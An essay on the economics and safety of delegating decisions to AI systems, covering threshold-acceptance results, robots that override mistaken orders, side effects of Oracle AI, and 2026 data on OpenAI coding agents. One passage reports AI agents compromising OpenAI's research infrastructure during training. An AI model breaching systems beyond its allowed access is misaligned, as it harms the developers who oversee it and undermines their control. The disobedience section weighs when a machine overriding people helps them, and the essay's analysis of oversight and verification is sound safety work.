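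Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that an unbroken range is best when the agent is informed and its preferences are close enough to the owner's. A range with a gap can be better when the agent sometimes knows nothing, a case Semenov considered. An uninformed agent would give every program 50 hours, although the owner would want 60. If the owner forbids everything between 44 and 55 hours, the uninformed agent moves to 55, which is closer to what the owner wants. Semenov compares such gaps to criminal law, under which a judge must either acquit the accused or choose from a set range of sentences.

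These results are hard to apply to AI because the principal must know how the agent's preferences differ from their own. The owner in the example knows that the agent wants exactly 10 hours less, but nobody has a comparable figure for a goal that a language model learned in training. The principal must also be able to describe the permitted choices and enforce the limit. That is easy for hours of testing or a spending cap, but much harder when the agent has so many possible actions that it may find some nobody thought to forbid.

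### Accepting only proposals above a threshold

A principal who cannot list the options can still set a standard for accepting one. Regulators do this when companies want to merge. The companies look for a way to structure the merger and propose one, and the regulator accepts or rejects it without seeing the alternatives.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculated how much a principal can lose this way. In their main model, the agent draws n candidates at random and proposes one. Each candidate has one value for the principal and another for the agent. The principal announces a threshold and accepts any proposal whose value to the principal is at least that high. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that with the right threshold, whatever the agent wants, the principal gets on average at least half the value of choosing directly from the same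 candidates.

The proof is short if no candidates tie. The principal sets the threshold so that there is an even chance that at least one candidate exceeds it. The best candidate is worth no more than the threshold plus the sum of the amounts by which candidates exceed it. Some candidate qualifies half the time, so the principal gets at least half the threshold on average. The principal also gets at least half the excess amounts on average, because whenever a candidate qualifies, there is at least an even chance that no other does, and then the agent has to propose that one.

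The result is often much better than half. Suppose the agent draws 10 candidates whose values to the principal are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The best candidate averages 91. With no threshold, an agent whose interests are exactly opposite to the principal's proposes the worst candidate, which averages 9. With a threshold of 77, the same agent must propose a candidate worth at least 77 or nothing. If it proposes the worst candidate that qualifies, the principal gets 78 on average, even counting the 7% of cases in which none qualifies.

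The 2023 survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* calls the principal's loss from delegating the "delegation gap". Kleinberg and Kleinberg found ways to narrow it. If the agent's interests are unrelated to the principal's, accepting only proposals above a threshold guarantees the principal about 63% of the best value. If the principal can also see how much a proposal benefits the agent, and demands more from proposals that benefit the agent greatly, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows.

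To set the threshold, the principal needs to know how many candidates the agent examined and how their values are distributed. The number is often easier to learn when the agent is a program rather than a company, because software can count candidates. The analysis also assumes that the principal can see exactly how much the proposal is worth to them and that no proposal is worth less than zero (c = 1 and L = 0 in the inequality). Both assumptions are more doubtful for AI. If they held, a designer could refuse every proposal worth less than their own answer and would risk only what they spend on the search and the check. But a designer may be unable to recognize a harmful proposal from a capable AI, and the harm from one such proposal can outweigh the gains from many good ones.

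### Machines that sometimes disobey

Another way to limit a machine is to make it follow orders, which protects people from the machine's mistakes but not from their own. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled a robot that uses a person's orders to infer what the person wants, then does whatever it estimates to be best. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a mistaken order.

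Suppose someone always wants tea but presses the coffee button by mistake one morning in ten. A machine that follows the button serves the right drink 90% of the time, while one that has learned the person's taste can ignore the button and be right every time.

Now suppose the person wants coffee after a bad night's sleep, which happens one night in five, and the machine has no information about sleep. If it always serves tea, it is right only 80% of the time, while the obedient machine is still right 90% of the time. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one.

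One proposed way to detect missing features is to have the robot obey for a trial period and record whether each order, taken alone, would make sense under some set of preferences it can represent. If many orders would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

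Milli and colleagues assume that the robot and the person want the same thing, and that only the person knows what it is. If training has given a system a different goal, it may disobey for reasons that don't benefit the person. The researchers conclude that robots should decide intelligently when to obey in the long run, but that designers should make them lean toward obedience for now.

### When the answer is known or people need to know it

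If the designer already has the best answer, V equals v, and the inequality never favors delegating. Any cost or risk of failure makes it a loss. People still run programs whose output they know, which is an exception to Herreshoff's remark. Someone who wants the numbers from 1 to 100 printed down a page knows what the page will look like, and uses a computer because it is faster and neater than writing by hand. Defending the remark on the grounds that the person does not know where each speck of ink will land would make it true of almost anything, so it would explain nothing about search.

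Small tasks may not be worth delegating even when the answer is unknown. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a floor below which the overhead of negotiating, specifying and verifying a task exceeds the task's value. They suggest doing short, predictable, low-stakes tasks directly.

In other cases, an answer is valuable partly because people know it in advance. Drivers can use either side of the road safely as long as everyone uses the same one. If a machine chose the side each morning, its choice might suit that day's traffic slightly better, but drivers who had not heard it would cause crashes. Similarly, a judge who ignored published rules and searched for the best outcome in every case might decide some cases better, but people could not tell beforehand what they were allowed to do.

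The designer can often avoid this conflict by delegating the choice of a rule but not its daily application. A railroad can use an optimizer to find a timetable that its planners could not have predicted, then publish it for passengers to read and keep to it for a year. The railroad gives up some efficiency, because the trains no longer adjust to each day's demand.

### Searches with side effects

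Checking an answer can protect the designer from a bad answer, but not from any effects the search has on the world before producing it. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) makes this objection to the proposal for an "Oracle AI", a superintelligence that would only answer questions and so, its supporters suggest, would need no goals. Yudkowsky argues that it would need goals to decide how to think, what information to collect and how to improve its own code. Similarly, a person has to buy a watch and look at it before they can answer "7:30", even though telling someone the time doesn't seem to involve pursuing a goal.

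An infinite penalty on every effect the machine has on the world, except through its answers, would give it no way to rank its options. A running computer moves electrons and gives off heat, so every option would incur the penalty and score minus infinity. A workable rule has to distinguish harmless effects from harmful ones, which brings back the difficulty of stating what people care about. Yudkowsky concluded that giving an Oracle the right goal would be hard, not that building one was impossible.

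The objection hardly matters for the 15-city tour program, because it reads a table, does sums and stops, but it does matter for agents that can run commands and use networks while they search. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks.

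The inequality needs a separate term for side effects, because checking answers does not reduce them. Suppose the company in the first example has a perfect check that costs $5,000, so delegating is worth $85,000, compared with $60,000 for its own plan. If there is also a 3% chance that the search itself does $1 million of damage, the value of delegating falls to $55,000, and the company should use its own plan. To reduce this risk, the company has to restrict what the optimizer can reach while it works.

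### What AI developers delegate now

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table's figures for technical questions and for building environments come from the same research and appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

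| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

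Delegating a task can save time even when the agent will probably fail. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task themselves if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes on average. At 25%, it saves 15 minutes.

This assumes the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed and takes ten hours to correct later, the average saving at a 46% success rate falls to about 20 minutes. At a 25% success rate, delegating loses about half an hour. The agents also cost money, and at list prices the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400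 worth of them a day in October.

The length of task worth delegating therefore depends on how much failure the designer can tolerate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, the figure had already reached four hours in early 2026. Naam attributes much of the difference to the benchmark's tasks being clearly defined, whereas real requests are often ambiguous. Experts also finish tasks in their own field faster than the generally skilled people METR used for comparison, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

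OpenAI's researchers still mostly choose what to search for. They credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas for the newer model with an agent. Many thought they were still better than agents at judging which ideas were worth testing, though one had no confidence that this would last.

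Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if its result can be checked. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the system splits the task into smaller ones until each has a suitable check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions. For example, an agent might draft an email freely but need permission to send it.

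Splitting a task makes each part easier to check, but as the SpecBench results showed, parts that pass their own tests may not work together, so the designer still has to check the whole. For tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research (an example from Tomašev and colleagues), that check may take as much expert labor as delegating was meant to save.
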